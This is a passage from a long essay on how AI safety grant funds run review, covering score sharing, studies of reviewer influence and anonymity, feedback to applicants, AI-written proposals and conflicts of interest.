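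The loss shrinks if the fund draws lots only among applications very close to the threshold, where the scores hardly differ, or gives better-scoring applications more tickets. Most of the benefit would then come from saving the hours reviewers spend arguing over whether a 2.8 should be a 2.9. A lottery would also make it easier to evaluate what difference the money made. Winners and losers would be alike on average, so the fund could compare them a few years later, although it would need many draws to detect a modest effect.

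Before holding a lottery, an AI safety fund should reject applications that might do serious harm and set aside those that divide reviewers for separate consideration. Scores of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 average 2.6, as do scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 2. A lottery based on averages would give both applications the same chance, even though two reviewers think the first is exceptional.

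## Who sees a reviewer's scores and notes

A fund has to decide when reviewers see one another's scores and reasoning, and whether donors, other funders or the applicant can read them too. Averaging scores helps most when reviewers make different mistakes, and if they all read the lead reviewer's verdict before scoring, they may all repeat the same one. But the lead reviewer may also have learned something the others need to know.

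### Before or after hearing from colleagues

The funds that average scores have mostly used open scoring, so reviewers see a colleague's views before giving their own. At the ARM Fund, the lead reviewer writes an assessment and gives a score, and the other fund managers then read the application and the assessment before adding their scores. The Long-Term Future Fund followed much the same order. The Animal Welfare Fund, which has the same parent organisation, has described a process in which the lead reviewer asks a second reviewer for input before scoring. All the managers then read both reviewers' conclusions, and those without a conflict of interest give a score.

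Open scoring saves time, because a part-time manager can read a summary much faster than she can investigate an application. AWF's managers also save time by discussing mainly applications with average scores near the 2.5 threshold.

The S-process is close to independent scoring followed by revision. The first values may not be fully independent, though, because reviewers in a 2021 round had already met to discuss which applicants interested them.

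Lightcone Commons is more open, and by default every reviewer and funder can see every other reviewer's funding order. A reviewer can keep her written notes private until she has made up her mind. Staff read each application when it arrives and attach several ratings of one to five stars, which she sees alongside it. After the launch, one commenter asked whether the staff would in effect become reviewers and steer money by their own criteria.

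Grantmaking.ai's organisers considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it. In the comments on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai*, Ethan Cole warned that reviewers might be swayed too much by the first few comments or by names they recognised. He suggested collecting people's initial views privately and comparing them with their views after the discussion. Matt Brooks, the platform's lead developer, replied that the team had thought about hiding scores and might do so in future.

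### What independence is worth

Suppose five reviewers each have a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a project deserves a grant, and the majority decides. If they judge independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

If the other four copy the first reviewer, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and the fund has used five people to get one opinion. Far less copying does the same damage:

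| Reviewers who copy the first one | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 84% |
| One | 78% |
| Two, three or four | 70% |

Once two reviewers copy the first, those three always form a majority, and the two who think for themselves can't change the result.

This calculation assumes that all five reviewers are equally well informed. Suppose the lead reviewer has spent two days on the application and is right 85% of the time, while the others have skimmed it and are right 60% of the time. If they score independently, the majority is right about 77% of the time, so the fund would do better if everyone copied the lead reviewer. But it would do equally well if the lead reviewer decided alone, and the other four could spend their time on something else. Recording five copied scores also makes the decision look better supported than it is.

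Sometimes one reviewer knows a fact that should decide the application. Suppose four reviewers give our physicist a 5 on a scale from −5 to +5. The fifth gives her −3 because he knows that another lab has already run the same experiment and found that the method doesn't work. The average is 3.4, so a fund with a threshold of 2.9 would pay for a study that had already failed. If the fifth reviewer told his colleagues what he knew, they would probably change their minds. Showing them only his score would help much less, since a −3 could also come from a dislike of the topic.

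Reviewers therefore need each other's facts more than their scores. A lead reviewer could circulate his notes from the video call, the referee's comments and any problems he found, but hold back his score and recommendation until the others have scored. He would still influence them through his choice of facts. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked reviewers to score proposals from a lead reviewer's mock comments, and varied the risks and weaknesses in the comments. The risks predicted the scores more strongly than the proposals' strengths did, so a summary that gives risks and strengths equal space may still lower scores.

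### Experiments with invented scores

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues tested how far reviewers follow other people's scores. They worked with Harvard Medical School on a real competition for short proposals to solve health problems with computing. 277 medical school faculty reviewed 47 proposals and gave each an overall score from 1 to 8. Most of them then saw an invented range of scores, such as 2–5, which they believed came from other reviewers. A small control group saw only their own scores again. Everyone could then revise their scores. The organisers used the first scores to choose the winners, so the invented scores did not affect who won.

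Reviewers who saw invented scores changed their own 47% of the time, and nobody in the control group did. Nearly everyone who changed moved towards the invented scores, usually by a single point. But when few applicants win, small changes can greatly affect who does. The researchers calculated that only two of six winners would have kept their places under the revised scores. The invented scores contained no information about the proposals, so there is no reason to think the applicants who replaced the others would have been better.

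Women changed their scores about 13 percentage points more often than men, and especially often in fields with few women. The most highly cited tenth of reviewers changed theirs about 24 points less often than the rest. These differences appeared even though nobody knew who the other reviewers were. The women's first scores were no further than the men's from the other reviewers' average, so they had no obvious reason to trust their own judgment less. In effect, open scoring gave more weight to the people who were least willing to change their scores. Status could matter more in a small fund, where reviewers know whose score they are reading, but this experiment didn't test that.

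Low scores seemed to influence reviewers more than high ones. Reviewers who had given a 7 or 8 lowered it 64% of the time, while those who had given a very low score raised it only 24% of the time. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined these results with a second experiment, in which 92 reviewers scored 50 proposals on microbes and human health for $250,000 in awards. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by about 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by about 0.45. Lane and colleagues concluded that sharing scores favours safe projects with few weaknesses over risky ones with great strengths.

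Boudreau (2026) is sceptical in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a review of experiments on peer review. A reviewer who gives the top score can only move down, and one who gives the bottom score can only move up, so comparing downward and upward moves partly compares high-scoring reviews with low-scoring ones. Among middling scores, which could move either way, reviewers moved down by 0.63 and up by 0.56. Boudreau estimates the difference at about 0.06, with a standard error of 0.10, so it could easily be zero. He also notes that nobody checked whether the novel proposals lost more than the conventional ones.

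Lane and colleagues did find a wider gap among middling scores, 0.91 against 0.51, when they compared each reviewer's responses to different proposals. But fewer reviewers contributed to that comparison, and its estimates are much less certain, so the evidence that people generally follow criticism more than praise is weak. There is better evidence that reviewers rarely abandon a very low score. They may be right to keep it if they gave it because of a fatal flaw, since other people's enthusiasm doesn't remove the flaw.

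This stubbornness matters most to a fund that relies on enthusiastic reviewers. Suppose an application has scores of 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1, and the two reviewers who gave it 5s behave like the high scorers in the Harvard experiment. If each independently has a 64% chance of lowering their score, there is a 41% chance that both will. A fund that approves anything with at least one 5 would then reject the project, although nobody had learned anything new about it.

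In the second experiment, reviewers also explained why they had or hadn't changed their scores. Among those who saw lower scores, 85% of the comments were about the proposal itself, such as its methods or likely impact, compared with 74% among those who saw higher scores and 62% among those who saw similar ones. One reviewer lowered a 5 to a 3 after seeing a range of 1–3, and wrote that the applicants hadn't explained how they would control for a confounding factor. Lane and colleagues think that low scores prompt people to look harder for weaknesses. Boudreau suggests that reviewers may instead be justifying a change they had already decided to make. Either way, the flaw may have been real, but the reviewer gave it more weight after seeing made-up scores.

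### What discussion adds

A colleague's argument can contain information that a bare number can't. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, studied what happens when reviewers talk. They filmed four mock NIH panels with 42 reviewers in all, drawing on the same 25 cancer research applications. Three members of a panel scored each application beforehand, and the panel then discussed the better-scoring half. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance:

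| | Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | Same three, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement within panels | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

If discussion had helped each panel find an application's true quality, the panels should have moved closer together. Instead they moved apart.

For example, two panels reviewed an application from an applicant with the pseudonym Molloy. Both started with an average of 3.0 on NIH's scale, where lower scores are better, but one finished at 3.0 and the other at 5.0. In the harsher panel, the three assigned reviewers had all announced final scores of 4 when the chair said that the concerns were serious and that 4 was "a very high score". Another member agreed, and all three reviewers changed their scores to 5. They had adopted the chair's idea of what a 4 should mean,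 without anyone mentioning a new problem with the application.

A shared idea of what a 4 means lets a fund compare applications more fairly within a round. But panel members may mistake their new agreement for evidence that they are right. The experiment included only twelve applications that more than one panel discussed, so the size of the drop between panels is uncertain.

NIH's procedure also encourages the rest of the panel to follow the assigned reviewers. Members who haven't reviewed an application in detail hear three colleagues announce their scores, and anyone who wants to score outside that range is expected to say so. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes the other members' scores as anchored to the announced ones. The 0.67 in the table therefore partly measures how well people follow this convention.

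Boudreau also discusses a Finnish experiment that Fogelholm and colleagues published in 2012. Two panels assessed the same 65 proposals on a six-point scale. In each panel, two reviewers scored each proposal independently, then the whole panel discussed it and settled on a final score. The two panels' final scores differed by at least two points for 26% of the proposals. When the researchers instead averaged each panel's two original scores, only 14% differed that much. Averaging tends to remove extreme scores, which explains a little of this gap. But with the averages, the panels also agreed slightly more often on which proposals deserved funding (69% of the time, against 65%). The discussions took a lot of time and did not make the results more consistent.

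The experts in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* already agreed before their meetings, but discussion can change who gets funded in other rounds. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. At 10%, a fund with 200 applications and 40 grants would reverse 20 decisions, giving ten of the grants to different people. The effect may be larger if the discussion includes people with different knowledge. *Peer review of health research funding proposals*, a systematic review, describes a national funder that brought patients and other non-scientists into the second phase of its first round. Of the 25 best-scoring proposals after that phase, only 13 had been in the top 25 before it. Scores alone can't show whether the patients knew things that the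 scientists didn't or just wanted different research.

A small fund can check whether its discussions add information by saving everyone's first scores and asking for a one-sentence reason whenever someone changes a score. The third reviewer of the physicist's application raised his 5 after hearing about her pilot, so that discussion added information. If he had raised it because his colleagues gave 7 and 8, the average would no longer have reflected his doubts, and the discussion would have added no information. If a fund finds that reviewers mostly change their scores because of their colleagues' scores, it could cancel the meeting and average the first scores.

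### Private notes and shared records

Scores are usually shared only within a funding round, but written notes can reach more people. On grantmaking.ai, applicants can read the public comments on their applications and respond to criticism. Reviewers and funders can also leave private notes, which donors can ask the organisers to see.

Lightcone Commons gives reviewers four settings for a written evaluation, none of which lets the applicant read it. Reviewers can keep it to themselves, share it with named people, show it to all funders and reviewers, or show it to everyone on the platform except applicants. On its home page, *The commons without the tragedy*, the platform promises prospective funders access to all applications and almost all evaluations before they commit any money. They can also see records of reviewers' debates. In later rounds, reviewers will be able to read earlier comments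 about an organisation if the commenters made them widely visible.

Applicants have less control over their own information. Anyone who can see an application on Lightcone Commons may show it to outside referees and may say publicly that the person applied. Applicants can leave out highly sensitive details and ask reviewers to contact them for those.

The main argument for private notes is that reviewers are more honest in them. In a field this small, a rejected applicant may later be the reviewer's colleague, employer or grantmaker. A reviewer who expected the applicant to read her notes might leave out that he had missed every deadline on his last project, and the next reviewer would have to discover it again. Frank notes also help donors who are choosing which reviewers to follow, because they need to know why each one likes or dislikes a project. Mowshowitz, who reviews for Lightcone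 Commons, says the only restriction on taking part is that people must be trusted to keep necessary confidences.

Giving donors access also makes reviewers accountable to the people with money, but not to the applicants they judge. At Lightcone Commons, reviewers' pay depends on how much money donors direct through them, and Habryka warns that reviewers who don't engage in discussion will probably direct less. Reviewers therefore have a reason to write notes that impress donors. A confident dismissal may impress them more than an honest "I don't know", and the applicant can't point out the mistake if it is wrong.

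Some of these errors would be easy to correct. A reviewer might write that the physicist's last grant produced nothing, when she has finished a paper but not yet published it. Sempere's follow-up of early Long-Term Future Fund grants showed that this kind of mistake is realistic. The physicist could correct the note with one email if she knew about it.

Sharing a reviewer's notes also spreads the reviewer's mistakes. Suppose a good project has a 50% chance of approval at each of four funds. If the funds judge it independently, there is about a 6% chance that all four reject it. If they all rely on the same reviewer's note, that chance is 50%. Lightcone Commons listed eight prospective funders for its first round, so one mistaken note could reach all of them at once and reappear three months later.

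Sharing notes can help funders avoid bad projects. Without shared records, someone who misused a grant could approach one funder after another until they found one that hadn't heard about it. Applicants whose project several reviewers consider dangerous could do the same. Funders therefore have reason to share warnings, but they also need a way to check them.

Funders could start by separating facts from judgments in reviewers' notes. "She has published nothing since 2024" is a factual claim, and a fund can ask the applicant about it without saying who made it. "I don't think she has good research taste" is a judgment, which can stay private. A fund could check the factual claims behind a rejection before sharing a negative note. It could also date every note so that later readers know how old it is. Checking the claims for every application would take too long, but negative notes that other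 funders will read are the most worth checking.

Confidential sources are harder to deal with. If a former supervisor said that the physicist abandons projects, asking the physicist about it may reveal who complained, and the supervisor may refuse to speak frankly again. The reviewer could look for independent confirmation or ask the physicist about her past projects in general terms. If neither works, he should at least mark the claim as unconfirmed, so that four funders don't treat one person's complaint as fact.

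### What applicants hear

Many applicants get only a form rejection. The Long-Term Future Fund gave feedback to some successful and unsuccessful applicants when it thought its perspective would be especially useful to them. AWF gives feedback only to applicants who ask. The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its reviewers to write some positive or negative feedback to the organisations they evaluate, according to a comment on Lightcone Commons' launch post. Its reviewers may remain anonymous, which protects them but can leave an applicant unable to tell whether criticism came from an expert in the subject or from someone judging outside their field.

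Reviewers have practical reasons for giving applicants little feedback. A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund who liked giving feedback still concluded that detailed comments were rarely worth the time. He thought the fund rejected most of the unsuccessful projects it had seriously considered because of doubts about whether the applicant suited the project, which are awkward to explain and hard for the applicant to address quickly. He also worried that people would take a hurried remark too seriously because it came from a funder. These are good reasons not to write every applicant a page of advice, but less convincing reasons not to send one sentence saying that the fund couldn't find any results from an earlier grant.

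Feedback from one reviewer can also mislead an applicant about why a fund made its decision. In an early Long-Term Future Fund round, one of five voting members published his assessments and discussed them with applicants. When one applicant answered his questions, the member replied that he had already supported the application, so it would have been more important to address the other members' doubts. He still thought the exchange was worthwhile, because the fund could consider the answers in the next round. To make feedback useful, a fund should tell applicants which objections affected the result.

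*David Kristoffersson's quick takes* suggests that AI safety funders who can't give individual feedback should share statistics with applicants instead. For example, reviewers could pick the main reason for each rejection from a short list, and the fund could publish the totals. Applicants would learn whether most rejected projects were out of scope, had weak plans or left reviewers doubtful about the team. This would take seconds per application and expose no one's private remarks. The physicist wouldn't learn from the totals which problem was hers, but the fund could also send her the reason her reviewer recorded.

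### Signed and anonymous reviews

The best evidence on whether anonymity makes reviewers more honest comes from medical journals. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, published in 1999, Susan van Rooyen and colleagues asked a randomly chosen group of reviewers to reveal their names to authors. Review quality and recommendations barely differed between the groups, but 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. A year later, Elizabeth Walsh and colleagues reported a trial at the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in which signed reviews were somewhat better and more polite, but more likely to recommend publication.

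Both trials suggest that signing has drawbacks, though neither suggests that anonymity is necessary for good reviews. If AI safety reviewers reacted like those at the *British Medical Journal*, a fund that required signatures would lose about one in six of the people who would otherwise agree to review. The loss could be larger in AI safety, where a reviewer is more likely to meet the applicant again and is deciding about someone's income rather than a paper. If signing also makes reviewers more lenient, a fund with a fixed threshold would approve more weak projects.

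Pseudonyms are a possible compromise. Lightcone Commons lets reviewers use them, and others on the platform can then follow each reviewer's priorities and comments from round to round. A donor can check whether "Reviewer K" was right about earlier projects without knowing who K is. In a small field, though, colleagues may recognise K from the notes. Habryka also expects pseudonymous reviewers to attract less money from new funders, who can't look up the reviewers' other work.

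## Hiding the applicant's identity from reviewers

In applicant-blind review, reviewers judge an application without knowing who sent it. Few funders hide the name until the final decision. The weakest form of partial blinding removes the name only from the front page. In a stronger form, staff redact every name and employer, or applicants write the proposal so that it doesn't identify them.

A funder can also have reviewers judge a proposal before they learn who wrote it. Applicants to NASA's applicant-blind programmes submit an anonymous scientific proposal and a separate document that names the team and describes its expertise and resources (NASA, 2024). In most of its yearly research calls, NASA tells reviewers who the applicants are only after they have rated every proposal. A funder could instead hide names during the first screening and reveal them for the finalists. Our physicist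 would then submit two pages about detecting hidden reasoning, and the reviewers would learn who she is only if she became a finalist.

No AI safety funder, prize or fellowship seems to have described a round that hid applicants' names from its reviewers. Some newer arrangements rule this out. Anyone can read most of an application on grantmaking.ai, and Max Harms, who runs the Corrigibility Research Fund, tells applicants to treat whatever they send him as public. Many reviewers will know the practice from their own research, though, because NeurIPS hides authors' names from its paper reviewers.

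### A bet on a person

A $40,000 grant for six months of research mostly pays for one person's time. The plan will probably change after the first experiment, and the funder then depends on the applicant's judgment about what to do next.

Harms says he often learns more from looking at who an applicant is than from reading what they sent. He bases this on his first grant round, in which more than 100 people applied and the median request was $25,000. He assumes that most applicants write to convince him and that many will lie. Anyone can write that they care about corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to accept correction, but it takes years to build a record of good work on it.

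He also admits that this approach gives known people more money than they should get and makes the field insular, and that supporting junior researchers and outsiders would often do more good. His ideal applicant is a relative outsider who was interested in corrigibility before he announced the fund, and he could not recognise that person without looking them up.

In 2019, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund wrote that one application's plan seemed good, but that he couldn't assess the applicant without spending time he didn't have. He thought this was probably why the round's grants leaned towards people the managers had dealt with before.

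A commenter found that worrying and argued that the fund shouldn't appoint managers who had no time to vet strangers. If time was so short, the commenter suggested, the fund could judge proposals blind, on quality alone. It could also check applicants in a more structured and nearly anonymous way, using their past achievements and answers to set questions.

The manager replied that vetting an unfamiliar applicant with a demanding plan takes at least five extra hours, and often ten, for interviews and testimonials. He expected the average grant to do more harm than good without that work. He estimated that an anonymous process would have added 250 to 500 hours to a round of about 100 applications, or half that if the fund first removed the weaker ones. The commenter thought it was reasonable for two people to work full time for a month to give away nearly $1 million.

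The commenter was right about the cost. At $100 an hour, 500 hours would have cost $50,000, or about 5% of the money. But the manager's difficulty was finding people with good judgment who didn't already have full-time jobs, and blinding doesn't make more of them available. It also discards what reviewers already know about some applicants, which takes no time to gather. The weakness in the manager's position is that the fund had limited time to vet people it didn't know. When that time ran out, it could reject a stranger without knowing whether they were worse than the applicants it funded.

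### Changing the name, or removing it

In *Little race or gender bias in an experiment of initial review*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) tested for bias among the same 412 reviewers who agreed so little about 48 NIH applications. They replaced the applicants' real names with invented ones that suggested a white man, a white woman, a Black man or a Black woman. Each reviewer scored three applications, two apparently from white men and the third from someone in one of the other groups.

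In an experiment with invented applicants, the same application got about the same score whatever name it carried. The researchers could rule out an advantage for white men of half a point or more on NIH's nine-point scale. They reran the analysis in 4,536 ways, and 99.7% of the tests for bias in favour of white or male applicants found nothing significant. A bias of less than half a point could still move an application across a threshold in close cases. Because the invented applicants had no reputations, the experiment didn't test how reviewers respond to a famous name.

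Nakamura, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers*, kept the real applicants and hid them. They took 1,200 applications that NIH had reviewed in 2014 and 2015. Black scientists had written 400 of them. White scientists had written the other 800, of which the team chose 400 to match the first group on earlier scores and other features, and 400 at random. Six new reviewers scored each application, three from the original and three from a version without names or institutions. Lower scores are better:

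| Applicants | Original | Redacted |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 4.13 | 4.17 |
| White, matched | 3.89 | 4.05 |
| White, random | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Redaction roughly halved the gap between Black and white applicants, but only because white applicants' scores got worse. The evidence for this is only suggestive. The main preregistered test showed no significant difference between redaction's effects on the Black and matched white groups, though a second test with the random group did show one.

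The team offers two explanations. Reviewers may have been giving well-known scientists and universities extra credit, and stopped when the names were removed. Or redaction may have weakened the applications themselves. A leader in some technique might rely on her name to show that she can use it, so removing her name would leave a gap in the methods. If the second explanation is right, the effect would fade once applicants learned to write for blind reviewers.

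Forscher and colleagues found no response to names that signalled race without a reputation, which makes reputation the likelier cause in the NIH experiment too. Reviewers' guesses about applicants also support this explanation. After allowing for other factors, Nakamura and colleagues found that reviewers who believed an applicant came from a poorly funded institution gave scores about 0.45 points worse, while those who believed the applicant was Black gave slightly better ones. But the reviewers guessed after scoring, so a weak application may have made them think the institution was a poorly funded one. They also knew the study was about anonymity, and some may have been careful not to look prejudiced.

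The clearest figures on prestige come from a computer science conference on web search that received 500 papers, described in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017). Two reviewers of each paper could see the authors' names and two could not. Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for a paper with a famous author, 1.58 for one from a top university and 2.10 for one from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper with a 25% chance of a favourable review when names are hidden, a famous author raised that chance to about 35% and a top company to about 41%. Papers with a female author did somewhat worse when reviewers saw the names, but the difference could have been chance. It became statistically significant only when the researchers combined it with earlier studies, some of which had no control group.

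These estimates may be too high. To separate reputation from merit, the researchers used the blind reviewers' opinions to measure each paper's quality. Each paper had only two blind reviewers, whose ratings had a correlation of 0.38. If famous authors' papers were better in ways that those two reviewers missed, the researchers would have counted some of that quality as favouritism.

In an experiment that Tomkins and colleagues describe, Okike and colleagues avoided the problem by giving every reviewer the same paper. They sent an orthopaedics journal's reviewers an invented study attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Of the 119 who replied, those who could see the names had about three times the odds of favouring it compared with those who could not. Few applicants for a small AI safety grant are that eminent, but some reviewers will have worked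 for the people they are judging.

Names also affect what reviewers choose to read. At the web search conference, where reviewers requested the papers they wanted to review, those who saw names requested about 20 on average, compared with 25 for those who didn't. They also slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. Lightcone Commons lets reviewers ignore most applications, so an unknown applicant can miss out on funding before anyone has judged the plan.

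### How well the hiding works

Reviewers can sometimes identify an applicant even after redaction. Nakamura and colleagues asked reviewers to name the applicant or research group behind each redacted application. They were right 22% of the time, wrong 6% of the time and otherwise didn't guess. They were right 27% of the time for the randomly chosen white applicants, who tended to be more established, and 19% of the time for Black applicants. Redaction therefore hides newcomers better than well-known people, who keep part of their advantage.

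Some reviewers also search for outside information. Forscher and colleagues told their reviewers not to use outside sources, but 139 of the 446 they recruited admitted looking something up. The researchers had to drop 34 who had discovered that a name was invented or had looked up one of the applicant's papers.

AI safety is much smaller than American medicine, and researchers often post early ideas online, so its reviewers would probably guess applicants' identities correctly more often. Hiding names can still help. In *HST Cycle 34*, a briefing for the Hubble Space Telescope's reviewers, Jones (2026) says the aim is to make a team's identity ambiguous and keep attention on the science, not to achieve complete anonymity. Each Hubble panel has also had an observer who steps in when the discussion moves from the proposal to the people behind it.

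Redacting applications takes staff a long time. NIH's contractor needed two to eight hours for each application, plus two to four hours of checking. Funders can avoid nearly all of this work by asking applicants to anonymize their own applications. STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) reports that only 5 of 833 proposals in Hubble's 2025 round were found to break the anonymity rules.

### Two funders that switched

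Astronomers submit proposals to compete for time on the Hubble telescope. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, analysed 15,545 proposals from 16 yearly rounds, in which men had a success rate of 23% and women 19%. The institute that runs the telescope first took the lead scientist's name off the front page, then cut first names to initials, then listed the team alphabetically. In 2018 it removed all names and told applicants to write anonymously. Johnson and Kirk found that the gap shrank from about five percentage points to about two over the five rounds with any of these changes.

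Only the last of those five rounds was truly anonymous. *(Un)conscious Bias in the Astronomical Profession* (2020) reports that women had a higher success rate than men in that round, 8.7% to 8.0%. NASA found the result encouraging enough to extend the method to its other telescopes. But *Hubble telescope test inspires changes to combat gender bias* reports just 40 winners, 12 of them women. If one fewer woman had won, the two rates would have been equal. Men did better again over the next three rounds. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), which studied a European X-ray telescope whose reviewers still see applicants' names, found no strong case for copying Hubble.

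The change for newcomers was larger and has lasted. Berkowitz (2021) reports in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* that scientists who had never led a successful Hubble proposal rose from about 5% of winners to 30%. In 2025 they were still 30% (41 of 136). Some of the increase may come from more newcomers applying once they thought they had a chance, which a fund worried about insularity would also welcome. The winners' demographics don't show whether the telescope now produces better science.

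The Arnold and Mabel Beckman Foundation is a closer match for an AI safety fund, since it is private and makes about ten awards a year to young scientists. Starting with its 2021 awards, it hid applicants' names in the first stage only. Applicants sent a four-page anonymous proposal, and panels of three reviewers chose about 100 applicants, who then sent full applications with names and letters of recommendation. Hultgren, Patras and Hicks (2024), in *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications*, compared the four years before the change with the years after it. The 25 most prestigious institutions sent about a third of the proposals throughout, but their share of the awards fell from 75% to 45%. The share of awards going to women didn't noticeably change.

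The effect lasted to the final awards even though later reviewers could see every name, probably because the finalists now included people whom the old screening would have removed. Reviewers also said the anonymous proposals were easier to read and their meetings were shorter. The comparison has weaknesses, most of which Hultgren and colleagues acknowledge. It covers only 38 awards before the change and 32 after, the pandemic reduced applications, the reviewers were different each year, and the foundation had told reviewers it was looking for prestige bias.

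Every Beckman applicant already had a faculty job, so a university had vetted them, and most people who apply for Hubble time are professional astronomers. Anyone can apply to a small AI safety fund, and Harms received some applications from obvious scammers. A fund like his takes a bigger risk if it never looks at who is applying. For such a fund, both examples are better evidence about blind screening than about blind final decisions.

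### A stranger with a strong plan and a known researcher with a thin one

Two hypothetical applicants each ask for $40,000. Ines has just finished a degree, has published nothing and knows nobody at the fund. She describes a clear first experiment, what result would prove her wrong and what she would do then. Carl, whose papers every reviewer has read, sends half a page about wanting to explore deception in AI models.

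| What reviewers know | Ines | Carl |
|---|---|---|
| Names from the start | Probably loses, because nobody has time to check her | Probably wins |
| No names at any stage | Wins, and nobody checks her | Loses |
| Names for finalists only | Reaches the final, where reviewers check her | Loses unless he writes more |

When reviewers are short of time, showing them names from the start puts Ines at a disadvantage, and she can do little about it because she can't acquire a track record by the deadline. Hiding names in the first stage puts Carl at a disadvantage instead, but he can fix that in an afternoon by writing out his plan rather than relying on his reputation. If he can't write one, the reviewers learn about a weakness that his name would have hidden.

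Hiding names for the whole process is much harder to defend. Ines may have an excellent plan but be unable to carry it out, and the fund would find out only after paying her. The manager still needs to spend five to ten hours vetting each finalist, but a blind first stage reduces the number of people to vet. With 20 finalists out of 100 applicants, the vetting would take 100 to 200 hours.

Carl has one good reply, which is that some researchers are valuable because they notice things nobody planned for. A fund might sensibly pay such a person to follow their curiosity for six months, but a blind reviewer can't tell that request from an empty one. A fund that wants to make these grants should run them separately and judge them openly on the person's record. It should treat applications from established organisations the same way, because nobody could disguise one from Redwood Research, and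 a reviewer deciding on millions of dollars needs to know who will manage the money.

The commenter's suggestion from 2019 could keep some of the track record in the blind stage. Someone who doesn't score applications could confirm a few facts about each applicant, such as "finished her last two grants on time" or "has led a project of this size", and pass them on without the name. That person could also check for friendships with the reviewers, since reviewers can't declare a conflict with someone they can't identify. The facts would favour experienced applicants, but one whom nobody at the fund had met would benefit as much as Carl.

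A fund could test this on its own reviewers at almost no cost. Reviewers would score the plan with the "who is involved" section hidden, then read that section and score again. After a round or two, the fund would know how often seeing the names changed the decision. It could also check whether the applicants whose scores rose had better records or were only people the reviewers knew.

### When AI writes the proposal

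A well-written proposal used to be some evidence that the applicant could think clearly and cared enough to spend a week on it. AI models can now write one in minutes, so reviewers can learn less about the applicant from the text.

Suppose 20 of a fund's 100 applicants could do their projects well. Before AI, 16 of those 20 would have written a strong proposal, and so would 16 of the other 80. A blinded reviewer who picked a strong proposal had a 50% chance of picking a capable applicant. With AI help, 18 of the 20 and 48 of the 80 send strong proposals. The chance drops to 27%, barely better than the 20% from picking at random. The blind stage also no longer saves much time, because 66 people pass it instead of 32.

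This is a serious argument against deciding on text alone, but a weaker one for showing names from the start. If proposals all look alike, reviewers who can see names will rely on them even more, and unknown applicants like Ines will find it harder to get funded.

Harms responds by counting obviously AI-written text against an applicant. He can think of innocent explanations, such as poor English or being too busy with research. The worse explanations he lists are that the applicant doesn't care enough to write a good proposal, is worse than the AI at writing or judging writing, or has told an AI agent to go and find money. He regrets that this hurts brilliant outsiders who don't know how to write a convincing application, but sees no way to avoid it. Another grantmaker, asked online about applications written entirely by AI, also preferred human writing. That grantmaker finds it difficult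 to tell applicants who used AI to express their own ideas from those who also took the ideas from it.

Reviewers would penalize an application's writing style more harshly if they could not see the applicant's name. If Harms dislikes the style of an application, he can look up the applicant and may find a good researcher who writes poor English. A blind reviewer cannot check this, so a fund that hides names should tell reviewers to ignore style and judge the content.

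The fund can also ask for things that are harder to generate with AI than prose. The physicist could attach the results of her pilot without her name on them. The fund could give everyone who passes the first reading the same short problem to solve in an hour under supervision, and have reviewers mark answers identified only by number. Neither would show whether she will still be working hard in month five, so the fund also has to talk to her and to people who have worked with her. Harms held video calls with the few finalists he was still unsure about, and such calls are worth more of a reviewer's time when proposals are written by AI.

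## Conflicts of interest

A conflict of interest is a tie or stake that could sway a reviewer's judgment of an application, whether or not it actually does. For example, a reviewer who shares a flat with an applicant has a reason to want her funded, because otherwise she may struggle to pay her half of the rent. He has a conflict of interest even if he would have given a stranger with the same plan the same score.

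A reviewer has a conflict of interest when they or someone close to them would gain or lose from the funding decision itself. Publishing on hidden reasoning in AI models, considering it the field's most urgent problem, or having met the applicant once at a conference does not create a conflict. Jason Green-Lowe has complained that reviewers from research backgrounds favour research. That preference is also an opinion, and recusal wouldn't fix the problem because a replacement would probably think the same.

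### The kinds found in AI safety

Reviewers who also work in the field may be employed by an applicant or sit on its board. Around 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed EA Funds, drafted a definition of a reviewer's "own organisation". It covered anywhere the reviewer had worked in the past 12 months or expected to work soon, any organisation where she sat on the board or had a substantial financial interest, and the employers of her partner and close relatives. She could not propose a grant to any of these organisations or take part in the decision, except to argue against the grant.

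People disagree about whether grantmakers should sit on the boards of organisations they fund. In the comments on *COI policies for grantmakers* (2023), a checklist for funders writing such policies, one reader argued that a funder may put someone on a board to monitor a large grant. Another replied that it is different when a charity applies to a fund where one of the charity's board members already works. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* generally discourages staff from joining boards, because board members owe the organisation loyalty and confidentiality, and suggests that staff attend as observers instead.

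A conflict of interest can also arise when someone works for two funders. In 2023 the chairs of the Long-Term Future Fund and another fund within EA Funds had both joined the staff of Open Philanthropy, which also supported EA Funds. *EA Funds organisational update* announced that both would step down as chairs to separate the organisations further.

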